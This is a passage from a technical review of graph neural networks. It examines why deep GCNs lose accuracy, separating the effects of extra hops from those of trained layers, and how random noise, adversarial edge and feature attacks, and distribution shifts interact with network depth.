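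These results are strong evidence that the extra hops are not the main cause of the decline within the first ten layers, at least on PubMed. PubMed is a sparse graph with about 4.5 links per node, so averaging mixes its classes slowly.

Peng and colleagues compared SGC and GCN on graphs of different densities, with 20 labels per class. They describe SGC in their abstract as stable up to 32 layers, but in their results table its accuracy on Cora fell from 79.9% at 4 hops to 69.6% at 32. The GCN's fell from 78.6% to 40.5%, so the hops alone lowered accuracy by about 10 points and the full GCN layers lowered it by 38. The table below shows the accuracy lost between 8 and 32 layers on three graphs.

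| Graph | Average number of neighbours | SGC | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 3 | 69.6 → 67.9 | 50.7 → 25.7 |
| Cora | 4 | 79.1 → 69.6 | 71.3 → 40.5 |
| Photo | 31 | 87.5 → 75.8 | 88.4 → 69.9 |

On CiteSeer, SGC lost less than 2 points, so almost all of the GCN's loss came from something other than averaging. On Photo, SGC lost 12 points and the GCN lost 18, so averaging could account for well over half of the loss. This difference would be expected from Wu, Chen and colleagues' analysis of mixing and denoising, since Photo has 31 neighbours per node and a few rounds already reach much of the graph.

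Peng and colleagues blame the GCN's larger losses on its trained weights, which they think speed up the collapse of the node vectors. But SGC also has no activations between its rounds of averaging. Park and colleagues found that the activation was the main reason vectors shrank to zero in untrained GCNs, so comparing the GCN with SGC can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the activations.

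### Few hops, many trained layers

Trained layers can cause accuracy to collapse even without message passing. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on PubMed's word features, without the citations, and found that accuracy dropped sharply as they added trained layers. Residual connections prevented most of the drop, both in these networks and in GCNs.

The plain GCN's training accuracy on PubMed also fell rapidly beyond four layers, which rules out overfitting as the explanation there. However, *Revisiting Over-smoothing in Deep GCNs* (2020) had suggested that overfitting might be the major factor, and Cong and colleagues' deep GCNs did fit their training data.

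On the much larger Arxiv graph, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues fixed the reach at ten hops and varied only the number of trained layers. SGC and APPNP lost a lot of accuracy beyond four trained layers. When the researchers added links from the original input to the later steps, accuracy stayed level or rose. The reach never changed, so it cannot have caused the decline.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling the Depth and Scope of Graph Neural Networks*, kept the neighbourhood small but still used message passing. Their method, shaDow-GNN, extracts a small subgraph around each node it has to classify and runs a GNN on that subgraph alone. One version builds the subgraph from up to 200 nodes that a random walk from the target is most likely to visit, nearly all of them within three hops. Adding layers lets the nodes of the subgraph exchange messages more often without bringing in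 new nodes.

One experiment compared three and five trained layers for GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT on five datasets. Five layers scored higher than three in 12 of the 15 comparisons, by at most 1 point, and lower in the other three, by at most 0.2 points. But an ordinary GCN also did slightly better with five layers than with three on two of the datasets, Flickr and Arxiv, so the experiment does not reach the depths at which trained layers usually fail.

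Their test with SGC is more informative about hops. They averaged the features up to 40 times, either over the whole graph or only within each node's subgraph. SGC has just one trained layer, so training problems are unlikely to interfere. Accuracy fell when they averaged over the whole graph, but not when they averaged within subgraphs.

Li, Han and Wu's limit explains the difference. On the whole graph, all nodes end up with the same sum S, but in shaDow-GNN each node has its own subgraph and therefore its own S, which summarises its surroundings. The loss therefore comes from the nodes that the later rounds bring in, not from repeated averaging itself. Those nodes also seem to add little useful information on some graphs. On a citation network of 111 million papers, shaDow-GNN used about 300 nodes per prediction and got 67.1%, the same as a GraphSAGE model that used about 400,000.

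*Bayesian Neighborhood Adaptation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a GCN with residual connections and a GAT both lost accuracy at large depths, but their accuracy stayed level when they could learn how many hops away to gather information from. The method also lets the network adapt its depth, so the results do not isolate the effect of the hops.

### Whether accuracy falls before the nodes become alike

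Kormann and colleagues suspect that the usual problem is uninformative receptive fields, meaning that the additional nodes a deep network reaches carry no useful information about the class. They think over-smoothing and the trained layers are usually not to blame. Their main evidence comes from comparing the depth at which accuracy fell with the depth at which node vectors became similar. They measured similarity after training, using the mean average distance (MAD) between the vectors of nodes within three hops of each other. On Cora, accuracy and MAD fell together at eight layers, and on PubMed they did so at 32 and 64. On Roman-Empire and Photo, accuracy fell first, while the node vectors still differed.

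Over-smoothing does not easily explain this order of events, but a training failure could also produce it. A network whose early layers have stopped learning can predict poorly while its vectors still differ. MAD may also miss the start of a collapse, since it tracked accuracy poorly in tests by Zhang, Deidda and colleagues.

The other models are a better test, because a four-layer GCN and a four-layer GCNII have the same receptive field. On Roman-Empire, going from two layers to four lowered the GCN from 41.5% to 27.3% but raised GCNII from 56.9% to 65.1%. On Photo, the GCN fell from 86.0% to 73.7%, while GCNII stayed at about 87%. If the extra nodes had added no useful information, the GCN could have lost this much only by handling them badly.

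Kormann and colleagues point out that GCNII can compensate for an uninformative receptive field because it keeps part of each node's original features. That could explain why its accuracy stays level on Photo, but not the 8-point gain on Roman-Empire, which must come from the two extra hops or the two extra trained layers.

GraphSAGE, which has separate weights for a node and its neighbours, also did well on Roman-Empire. Combined with PairNorm, it got 66.1% with two layers, 66.6% with eight and 62.3% with 16. A GCN applies the same weights to a word and its neighbours, although neighbouring words usually belong to different classes. The problem on this graph is therefore more likely to be how the GCN mixes the nodes than which nodes it reaches.

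Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, tuned GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE with one to ten layers on 18 datasets, including Roman-Empire. They found that deeper networks tended to do better on heterophilic graphs, where residual connections helped most. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that distant nodes are useless on such graphs, though their networks were not very deep.

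Kormann and colleagues did not measure how much information about the class the nodes at each distance contain, so it is still a hypothesis that the receptive field is uninformative. They ask other researchers to develop statistics that would measure this.

### When faster mixing makes training fail

Kormann and colleagues also tested whether over-squashing limits deep networks. They tried three methods that change the graph's links to help information travel, and none consistently improved accuracy. One of them, expander graph propagation (EGP), is also a useful test of hops because its averaging mixes distant nodes much faster without changing the number of trained layers. In every second round, EGP replaces the real links with those of an expander graph, a sparse graph in which any node can reach any other in a few steps.

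With four layers, the ordinary GCN got 74.3% on Cora and the version with EGP got 31.9%. On Arxiv, they got 54.2% and 23.8%. On PubMed, there was no loss at four layers, but at eight layers the GCN got 83.0% and the EGP version got 69.1%. Averaging can therefore do severe damage at a depth where the trained layers alone would not.

The result on Cora is again exactly 31.9% with no variation between runs, so the faster averaging probably made the network impossible to train. In Keriven's theory, errors passed back through the averaging steps cancel sooner on a graph that mixes quickly, which may explain this. If so, hops and trained layers are not separate causes whose effects add up. However, the expander links ignore the content of the papers, so they bring in much worse neighbours than a real extra hop would.

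### Better training with the same hops and layers

If a deep GCN fails because of its training, a better training method should fix it without changing its number of hops or trained layers. Peng and colleagues tested this with layer-wise gradual training. They train a one-layer GCN until it stops improving, freeze its weights and add a second layer. The new layer's weight matrix starts as the identity matrix, so at first the layer only averages and applies the activation. While the new layer trains, the earlier layers' weights can change only by the addition of a product of two thin matrices, which limits how much they can change. They repeat this for each further layer.

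A 32-layer GCN trained this way got 81.1% on Cora, compared with 40.5% for ordinary training and 69.6% for SGC with 32 hops. The 32 hops did not prevent good predictions, but the same method got 80.9% with four layers, so the other 28 added almost nothing.

Other changes to training also have large effects. *Exploring and Improving Initialization for Deep Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found that accuracy could drop by over 30% between 4 and 32 layers with conventional starting weights, and that better starting weights made the decline more gradual. In *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs* (2024), batch normalisation raised the accuracy of a 20-layer network from 46.0% to 84.0% on Cora and from 6.0% to 56.7% on Arxiv. The Arxiv result was still well below the 68.3% reached by networks whose depth was not fixed at 20.

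Batch normalisation does more than aid training, however. It subtracts the average over all nodes from each feature, which removes part of what repeated averaging makes the nodes share. Its success therefore fits both explanations, lost gradients and over-smoothing.

### Deep networks on large graphs

Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues built deep GNNs for large graphs by replacing the attention step of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with GCN averaging. Each block normalises the vectors, averages them over the neighbours, applies trained weights and adds the result to the old vectors through a residual connection. A second trained layer then processes each node separately, with its own residual connection. The table shows the scores with and without the residual connection around the averaging step. The score is accuracy for Arxiv and ROC-AUC for Proteins. Guessing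 gives a ROC-AUC of 50%.

| Layers | Arxiv, with residual | Arxiv, without | Proteins, with residual | Proteins, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 81.4 | 76.8 |
| 4 | 73.7 | 71.4 | 82.6 | 70.0 |
| 6 | 73.8 | 39.7 | 83.2 | 68.5 |
| 8 | 73.7 | 25.9 | 83.4 | 64.2 |
| 12 | 73.7 | 26.6 | 83.5 | 65.9 |

With the residual connection, 12 hops and 24 trained layers did no harm on either graph, and most of the small gain came within the first six blocks. Without that connection, the Arxiv network collapsed between four and six blocks, even though it still had normalisation and the residual connection around the second trained layer.

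Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues explain this with a proof about a graph where every node links to every other. One round of averaging gives every node the same vector, so no later layer can tell them apart. If the network adds each node's old vector back, the information survives unless the weights happen to cancel it exactly.

Real graphs lose information much more slowly, and the ablation may have another flaw. The network multiplies the output of each averaging step by a factor that starts at one millionth, so that each new block, which has a residual connection, initially changes the vectors very little. Without that connection, the same factor would shrink the whole signal to almost nothing. If the researchers kept the factor when they removed the connection, part of the collapse could be due to the starting values rather than to the averaging.

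Ordinary residual connections do not always keep a deep GCN accurate. In the 2023 Cora experiments mentioned above, a GCN with these connections reached 80.1% accuracy at 16 layers but only 36.5% at 64, while GCNII stayed near 76%. *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* (2026) reports that plain GCN and GAT also deteriorate rapidly with depth on Photo and Chameleon, while its own design stays almost level.

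### How the blame divides

On sparse citation graphs, plain GCNs collapse within the first ten layers or so mostly because the added trained layers are hard to train, including the effects of their activations and starting weights. This is the best-supported conclusion because it rests on experiments that vary the trained layers and the hops separately. Overfitting is a less likely cause of the collapse, since training accuracy usually falls as well.

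The extra hops also do damage, but more slowly than the extra trained layers, with a loss of about 10 points over 28 further hops on Cora. They do more damage on dense graphs, where they may cause much of the decline. No experiment here divides the damage between hops and trained layers in a way that would hold for every graph, partly because fast averaging can itself make the weights harder to train.

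Even when trained well, most deep networks still fail to beat shallow ones on these datasets. The most likely reason is that nearby nodes already contain most of the useful information, as Kormann and colleagues suspect and shaDow-GNN's small subgraphs suggest. If so, the failure has more to do with the datasets than the networks. In *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2025), a benchmark whose tasks depend on distant nodes, models designed to use distant information remained accurate with more than 17 layers, while GCNs levelled off or got worse.

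## Whether more hops spread corrupted and adversarial data further

Extra hops usually add little useful information on clean graphs, and on corrupted graphs they can also bring in false information. A wrong feature vector five hops away can affect the prediction of an eight-layer GCN but not a two-layer one. The harm depends on how strongly the distant node influences the prediction.

### How an altered feature travels

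Suppose someone changes the input features of node u, and the difference between the old and new vectors has length δ. In one GCN layer, a node i receives this change multiplied by its averaging weight Âᵢᵤ. The weight matrix then stretches it by at most s, the largest singular value of any weight matrix, and the ReLU cannot enlarge it. In the next layer, every affected node passes its own change on in the same way. Adding up all the routes from u to a node v gives, after L layers,

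change in v's vector ≤ sᴸ × (Âᴸ)ᵥᵤ × δ

The sensitivity bound uses the entry (Âᴸ)ᵥᵤ to limit how much node u can influence node v after L layers. This entry is the sum, over all walks of L steps from u to v, of the product of the averaging weights along each walk, where a step may also stay in place. It is zero if u is more than L hops from v. The theory of over-squashing rests on the same bound, since a node with little influence cannot pass on useful information either.

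For example, in the loop-free graph with ten neighbours per node, each weight is 1/11, so the entries are shares of v's final vector.

| Rounds | Other nodes within reach | Share of one direct neighbour | Share of one node two hops away | Share of one node three hops away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0 |
| 3 | 910 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| 4 | 8,200 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

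With three rounds instead of one, an attacker can affect v through 91 times as many nodes, but each has less than a fifth of the influence that a direct neighbour has after one round. An attacker who can alter only one node other than v therefore does less damage to the three-round model. But an attacker who can alter all 810 nodes three hops away controls 61% of v's vector.

The number of paths can matter more than the distance. If a node two hops from v links to all ten of v's neighbours, its share after two rounds is 10/121, or 8.3%, five times that of a direct neighbour. Such nodes are common in tightly knit groups, where most members share many neighbours.

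The factor sᴸ grows quickly with depth, but it scales true and false information alike. Large weights make a model more sensitive only if they amplify the attacker's change more than the rest of the signal, which a skilled attacker will try to arrange. A change to a node three hops away must also be 121 times as large to match a direct neighbour's effect on a one-layer model. On Cora, where each paper has 1,433 features that are either zero or one, flipping all of a paper's features changes its vector only about 38 times as much as flipping one. Where features are measurements with no upper limit, one extreme value could still do damage from far away.

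### How a false edge travels

An altered feature enters the network once, at the start, but a false edge carries messages in every round. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, derived separate limits for the two cases. For altered features, the most that a GCN's output can change grows like gᴸ, where g depends on the sizes of the starting and trained weights and on the number of training epochs. For altered edges, it grows like

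gᴸ × (1 + L × gᴸ)

If g = 1.5 and every node has the same number of neighbours, going from two layers to eight multiplies the first limit by 11 and the second by 427. The real g in their formula is far larger because it contains the factor 2ᵗ for t epochs, about 10⁶⁰ after 200 epochs. They note that a small learning rate makes this growth much slower. The limits are a good reason to treat edge errors and feature errors separately, but they cannot predict how much accuracy a particular network will lose.

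In the ten-neighbour graph, a single false edge does much less than these limits allow. Suppose an attacker links v to a node w in a distant part of the graph, and every node takes the plain average of itself and its neighbours. The share of v's vector that comes across the false edge is 8.3% after one round, 8.3% after two and 9.0% after three. This share comes from w alone after one round, from w and its neighbours after two, and also from their neighbours after three. From the second round on, each of v's true neighbours gets about 0.8% of its vector from across the false edge. The extra rounds therefore barely increase the damage at v, but they spread a little of it to nodes that the attacker did not touch.

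Many false edges are a bigger problem, because they mix the classes more in every round. In the earlier example with 1,000 nodes, each node has ten neighbours, and eight of them share its class. Adding 30% more edges at random gives each node three more neighbours, about half from the other class. Each round then multiplies the gap between the class means by 6/13 = 0.46, compared with 0.6 before. The extra neighbours also cancel noise slightly faster, and the table includes this effect.

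| Rounds | Best possible accuracy, clean graph | Best possible accuracy, 30% random edges added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 66% |
| 2 | 82% | 76% |
| 3 | 96% | 78% |
| 4 | 85% | 64% |
| 5 | 73% | 57% |

Random edges lower accuracy by 2 points with one round of message passing and by about 20 with four, so by that measure extra hops make the model less robust. But the three-round model is still the most accurate on the noisy graph, 12 points ahead of the one-round model. The fewest rounds are therefore not necessarily the best choice for someone who expects noisy edges and cares about accuracy.

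### Experiments with random edges

Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) ran the closest published test of this prediction in *DropMessage*. They added random edges (up to 30%) to three citation networks and trained several models on each version. Their GCN had two layers, and their APPNP spread its predictions over ten hops. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 runs.

| Dataset | GCN, no added edges | GCN, 30% added | APPNP, no added edges | APPNP, 30% added |
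|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.7 | 75.4 | 81.5 | 73.5 |
| CiteSeer | 70.8 | 65.2 | 70.6 | 60.9 |
| PubMed | 79.0 | 72.1 | 79.8 | 71.1 |

The GCN lost between 5 and 7 points, and APPNP lost between 8 and 10. APPNP matched or beat the GCN on the original graphs but was behind on all three noisy ones. A two-layer GAT, which has the same reach as the GCN, also lost less than APPNP on every dataset. Based on the block-model example, we would expect this pattern if reach were the cause. However, the experiment did not isolate depth, because APPNP also has a residual connection, makes its predictions before spreading them, and had 64 hidden units compared with the GCN's 16. A proper test would run APPNP with two, five and ten hops on the same noisy graphs, which Fang and colleagues did not do.

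DropMessage deletes random entries of the messages between nodes during training. It raised the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 80.7% to 83.3% on the original graph, and from 75.4% to 77.3% with 30% added edges. The added edges therefore reduced accuracy slightly more with DropMessage (6.0 points) than without it (5.3 points).

Random edges do more damage when true edges are also removed. When Fang and colleagues replaced 30% of Cora's edges with random ones, the GCN fell to 72.0%, compared with 75.4% when they only added edges. In *A Comparative Study on Robust Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noises*, Zhang and Pei (2022) tested eight models on Cora and CiteSeer with noise ratios from 5% to 80%, and also found that replacing edges generally hurt more than only deleting or only adding them.

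They also varied where the noise fell. Local noise changed the edges of the best-connected nodes. Community noise replaced edges within a densely linked group with others in the same group, and edges between groups with others between groups. Global noise did the same with sets of nodes with similar structural roles, such as bridges between groups, wherever they are in the graph. Global noise hurt almost all the models most. Community noise had very little effect when it replaced or added edges, probably because two members of the same group are usually a few hops apart already, so a false edge between them barely changes which nodes the network averages over. Zhang and Pei did not compare depths, so they could not test whether a larger reach makes global noise worse.

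### Edges that an attacker chooses

Deliberate changes to a graph do much more damage than random ones. Xie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architecture Search for Graph Neural Networks*, used Mettack, an attack that plans its changes against a two-layer GCN used as a substitute for the real target. When Mettack changed 25% of Cora's edges, a GCN's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 43.8%. Fang and colleagues' GCN lost only 5 points to 30% random edges. The two groups used different numbers of labelled papers, but that cannot account for a difference of this size.

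In the experiment most relevant to depth, Xie and colleagues drew 300 network designs at random, trained them all with the same settings, and measured how much accuracy each lost when Mettack changed 5% of Cora's edges. Designs with more message-passing layers lost more. This result is a little more convincing because Mettack optimizes its edge changes against a two-layer GCN, which might have been expected to hurt two-layer networks most.

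The evidence is still thin. Xie and colleagues tested designs with at most three layers, fewer than the depths at which plain GCNs collapse. The designs also differed in how they weighted neighbours, whether they filtered out suspicious edges, and how they combined a node's vector with its neighbours' vectors, and the effect of depth is reported only in a plot that pools all of them. The best robust design their search found had one layer on PubMed, two on Cora and on part of the Arxiv graph, and three on CiteSeer and Photo. Fewer layers were therefore not always better, although these designs also included defences that could make a third layer safer.

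In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved for a simplified two-layer GNN without activations that, on homophilous graphs, changing an edge at the target does more damage than changing one farther away. In this setting, only adding a link to a different class or removing a link to the same class raises the model's error at the target. In their experiments on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, Nettack, an attack on individual nodes, made one change per target. Of the 424 effective changes, 423 added an edge, and all 424 lowered homophily.

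Nettack also tends to pick partners with few links, and the GCN's averaging weights explain much of this. If the target has three neighbours, a new partner that had one link gets a weight of 1/√(5 × 3) = 0.26, and one that had 99 links gets 0.04. A partner with few links also keeps more of its own features during averaging, so the features it sends the target point more clearly to the wrong class.

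The same reasoning suggests that nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack. Under plain averaging, one false neighbour makes up a third of the vector of a node with one true neighbour, but only about 1% for a node with 100. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, which re-evaluated seven attacks with more than 453,000 training runs. On homophilous graphs, the attacks made undefended models misclassify only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets, while nodes with few links were much more vulnerable. Earlier studies had usually chosen targets without considering how many neighbours they had, which made GNNs look more fragile than they are.

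Ngo and colleagues tuned the number of layers on clean data, separately for each model. Their results therefore apply to networks as people would build them, but do not compare depths. Tuning changed the results a lot, with one attack's success against GIN differing by 15 points on average between tuned and untuned versions. Any study that compares a shallow network with a deep one under attack could easily go wrong by tuning only one of them.

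The benchmark also shows how little researchers know about attacks on large graphs. On Arxiv, only three of the seven attacks finished within 120 hours. Researchers have tested attacks most on Cora and CiteSeer, the graphs where deep networks help least.

### Attacks on heterophilic graphs

On a heterophilic graph, an attacker can sometimes do harm by linking a node to another of its own class, but only because of the second hop. Suppose the target node has very few neighbours of its own class, and the attacker links it to a well-connected node of that class. After one round of message passing, the new neighbour's vector consists mostly of features from its own neighbours, which belong to other classes. In the second round, it passes these features on to the target.

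Zhu and colleagues worked out when this happens in their simplified two-layer model. If there are five classes and the target has ten neighbours, the partner needs at least seven neighbours. Even if the partner has 20, an edge within the class does harm only when less than about 8% of a node's neighbours share its class. When the partner has fewer neighbours, the harmful edges are again those that join different classes. In practice, on the two heterophilic graphs, Nettack almost always chose partners with one or two neighbours and never chose one with more than five. The second-hop attack is therefore possible in theory, but Nettack had more effective attacks available.

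Zhu and colleagues recommend giving a node's own vector a separate weight from its neighbours' vectors, because false edges cannot change the node's input features. In their test, Nettack could change as many edges at each target node as the node had neighbours. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy on the target nodes after training on the attacked graph. FB100 is a social network with two classes, and its links depend very little on class.

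| Model | Separate weight for own vector | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | FB100, clean | FB100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No | 82.8 | 18.3 | 56.1 | 0.0 |
| GAT | No | 84.4 | 13.9 | 60.6 | 0.6 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 82.2 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 33.9 |
| APPNP | Yes | 72.2 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 36.7 |

APPNP lost 14 points on Cora and the GCN lost 64, the reverse of their order under random edges. Several differences could explain this. Half of the links at the attacked nodes were false, so a model that always keeps some of the node's own features has a large advantage. Nettack also planned its changes against a GCN, so they probably worked less well against APPNP. APPNP started 10 points behind on the clean graph, which suggests that it relied less on the links. All the models had two layers, so the experiment does not test deeper ones.

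Ngo and colleagues found that the first false edge does more harm on heterophilic graphs. With one change per target, attacks made undefended models misclassify 34% of targets on heterophilic graphs and 28% on homophilous ones. With five changes, the homophilous graphs fared worse, at 52% compared with 47%. The best attack also depends on the graph. Nettack ranked first on the homophilous graphs and second to last on the heterophilic ones, so doing well against Nettack alone may be weak evidence that a defence is robust on heterophilic data.

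### When more averaging dilutes the damage

More hops can make a model more robust when the features are wrong but the edges are right. Suppose one node in ten has useless features, scattered at random over the ten-neighbour graph. A classifier that ignores the graph will fail on those nodes. If the model averages over neighbours, the mean share of a node's vector that comes from useless features stays at about 10% however many rounds it runs, but the share varies less from node to node. Its standard deviation is 9 percentage points after one round and 2 after three. After three rounds, almost every node's vector is therefore about 90% useful features, which is enough for most classifiers. Further rounds help only until the harm from mixing outweighs this benefit.

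Residual connections undo part of this dilution. After three rounds, a node's own features make up about 13% of its vector in APPNP with α = 0.1, compared with 2.3% under plain averaging. If those features are wrong, the residual connection adds the error back in every round. In *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021) found that residual connections improve performance on ordinary data but make GNNs much more vulnerable to abnormal features. Their model, AirGNN, adjusts the strength of the connection for each node, so that a node whose features differ sharply from its neighbours' relies more on the neighbours.

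A residual connection protects a node against false edges but exposes it to errors in its own features, so the best strength depends on which kind of corruption is more likely. A strong residual is safer in a social network where anyone can send friend requests but the platform verifies profiles, while a weak one is safer in a sensor network with reliable wiring but faulty sensors.

### Guarantees against attack

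Experiments show only that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. One way to get one is randomised smoothing, which deletes edges at random many times over, classifies the node each time and takes a majority vote. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, use the fact that deleting edges intercepts messages. An attacker who controls the features of node u can change only those votes in which at least one message from u reached the target. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, and messages from u get through with probability Δ, the prediction is safe whenever

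p − Δ > 1/2

Suppose each edge survives with probability 0.4. A message from a direct neighbour gets through 40% of the time, one from two hops away along a single path 16% of the time, and one from three hops away 6% of the time. This makes it easier to guarantee safety against distant attackers, but more layers also add paths. Suppose the attacker u is a direct neighbour of the target and shares three other neighbours with it. In a one-layer model, Δ, the probability that a message from u reaches the target, is 0.4, and a prediction with 95% of the votes is safe. In a two-layer model, messages can also come through the shared neighbours, so Δ rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.84³ = 0.64 and 95% of the votes is no longer enough. On a graph with many triangles, a node can therefore lose its guarantee when a second layer is added, even if the attacker is right next to it. Deleting more edges would restore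 the guarantee but usually lower accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues used a different form of smoothing, which covers changes to the edges. Models with separate weights for a node's own vector were up to 11 times as certifiably robust as those without, though all the models again had two layers.

Another kind of theory concerns whether robustness on the training data carries over to new data. Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, study networks that classify whole graphs. They bound the gap between the error on attacked new graphs and the error on attacked training graphs. For a GCN with l layers, leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, the limit is

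l × (B + ε) × √(KR) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_l) / (γ√m)

B is the greatest length of a node's feature vector, ε is how far the attacker can move that vector, and K is the number of classes. Each sᵢ is the most that layer i's weights can stretch a vector, and m is the number of training graphs. A training graph counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right by a margin of γ. R sums a measure of each weight matrix's complexity, so it grows roughly in proportion to l. This limit depends on K where earlier limits of this type depended on the width of the layers, which is usually much larger.

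Going from two layers to eight multiplies the limit by 8 if every sᵢ is 1, and by about 91 if every sᵢ is 1.5. Like the earlier bounds, the limit can rise while the actual gap stays the same, and Liang and colleagues ran no experiments. The attack affects the limit only through B + ε, so letting the attacker move the features by 10% of their greatest length raises the limit by 10% at every depth. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect attacks to widen a deep network's gap by a larger proportion than a shallow one's.

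The limit also holds however many edges the attacker changes, because the averaging matrix never increases the norm of the table of vectors, whatever the graph. It is therefore the same for one false edge as for a completely rewired graph, and it doesn't depend on how far the changed edges are from the target. Liang and colleagues leave a finer analysis of how edge changes alter the averaging to future work.

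## Whether more hops hurt when the test data differ from the training data

An attacker changes some links and leaves the rest of the graph the same. When a model is used on a new graph, or on the same graph some years later, all the features and links may follow a different pattern from the training data, even though none of them is wrong. Extra hops can reduce or magnify the effect of this shift, depending on what has changed.

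### What can change

*A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides these changes into covariate shifts and concept shifts. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between the training and test data, so P_train(A, X) ≠ P_test(A, X), where A stands for the links and X for the features. The difference can be in the features, the links or the size of the graph. For example, recent papers in a citation network may use new words, and few other papers cite them yet.

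In a concept shift, the rule that connects the inputs to the labels changes, so P_train(Y | A, X) ≠ P_test(Y | A, X). For example, if researchers in two fields start citing one another, a citation becomes weaker evidence that two papers share a field, even if the papers use the same words and have as many links as before. Message passing is especially vulnerable to this fall in homophily because every hop relies on the classes of the neighbours.

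### One model on six test graphs

The block model makes these changes easy to compare. The training graph again has 1,000 nodes in two classes, and each node has ten neighbours, eight of them from its own class. This time the class means of the single feature are one standard deviation apart, so the separation z starts at 0.5 and a classifier that ignores the graph gets 69% of the nodes right. Wu, Chen and colleagues' formulas for mixing and denoising give the accuracy on test graphs that each differ from the training graph in one respect. The figures are idealised because the calculation leaves out paths that double back and keeps the model's cutoff at its training value, halfway between the two classes.

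| Test graph | No hops | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training graph | 69% | 83% | 96% | 99.97% |
| 60% of neighbours share the node's class | 69% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| 20% of neighbours share the node's class | 69% | 17% | 96% | 0.03% |
| Five neighbours per node instead of ten | 69% | 75% | 82% | 89% |
| Feature noise twice as large | 60% | 68% | 82% | 96% |
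| Every feature higher by half a standard deviation | 67% | 63% | 50% | 50% |

When the share of same-class neighbours falls from 80% to 60%, each round of message passing multiplies the gap between the classes by 0.2 instead of 0.6, while the noise falls as fast as before. The separation is therefore 3 times smaller than on the training graph after one hop, 9 times after two and 27 times after three. The one-hop model's accuracy falls from 83% to 62%, and the three-hop model's falls from almost perfect to little better than guessing. Both are then less accurate than the classifier that ignores the graph. Allowing for paths that double back, the three-hop model's accuracy would fall from about 93% to 52%.

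Retraining the three-hop model on the 60% graph would still give 55%, because the best cutoff lies halfway between the classes on both graphs. The problem is the number of hops. Tuning it on nodes from the training graph would select three, but the best number for the test graph is zero.

The result is less clear when homophily falls less. If 70% of a node's neighbours share its class, the idealised three-hop model is still more accurate than the one-hop model, at 84% against 74%. But correcting for paths that double back lowers the three-hop model's accuracy to about 67%, below the one-hop model's.

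The deeper model stays ahead under other shifts. With half as many neighbours, the three-hop model loses 11 points and the one-hop model loses 8, but three hops still does best. When the noise in the features doubles, the three-hop model loses only 4 points and the one-hop model loses 15, because three hops average over so many nodes that most of the extra noise cancels.

The shift in the last row of the table is also in the features, but it has the opposite effect. Averaging cannot remove it, just as it cannot remove the noise that all nodes share after many rounds. After two hops, the gap between the classes is so small that the model puts every node in one class. Subtracting the average feature of the test nodes would again solve the problem, provided the two classes are still the same size.

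In the third row, the graph changes from homophily to heterophily. The classes now swap sides in every round, so models with one or three hops get almost everything wrong. The two-hop model does as well as before because a neighbour's neighbour usually has the node's own class in both graphs. Using only even numbers of hops would therefore protect a model against this reversal, but less so with more classes. If all links join different classes, two rounds preserve the whole gap between classes when there are two classes, a quarter of it when there are three, and about 1% when there are ten.

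### A large shift in the features

*From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* tested an extreme shared feature shift. The mean of the test graph's features was about five standard deviations from the training graph's mean, and their spread was also different. It compared small and large versions of two architectures.

| Model | Layers | Units per layer | Error, normal test | Error, shifted test | Increase |
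|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, small | 2 | 32 | 2.77 | 691 | 249 times |
| GCN, large | 4 | 128 | 3.45 | 457 | 133 times |
| GAT, small | 2 | 32 | 2.54 | 805 | 316 times |
| GAT, large | 4 | 128 | 3.42 | 165 | 48 times |

The four-layer networks lost less, the opposite of what the block model predicts for a shared shift. However, the study did not isolate the effect of depth, because these networks were also four times as wide as the small ones and, unlike them, used dropout and batch normalisation. For most of the models, the standard deviation between runs was about as large as the mean. All four models also predicted poorly on the shifted graph, where the correlation between their predictions and the true values was at most 0.23.

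We can learn little about hops from the task itself. Each node's target was a fixed weighted sum of its own six features plus a little noise, and this rule stayed the same on the test graph, so a linear regression that ignored the links would have predicted the shifted targets almost perfectly.

### Nodes that differ from the rest of their graph

A model can meet unfamiliar neighbourhoods without leaving its graph, because homophily varies from node to node. Deng and colleagues studied this case on a block model in which groups of nodes have different shares of same-class neighbours. Let pᵢ be that share for node i, and qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ. Their proof gives the gap between the classes for nodes like i after L hops, as a fraction of the original gap:

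(pᵢ − qᵢ) × (p̄ − q̄)^(L−1)

where p̄ and q̄ are the averages over the whole graph. Only the first hop depends on the node's own neighbours. The later ones depend on the average node, because the model assumes that a node's neighbours are a random sample of all the groups.

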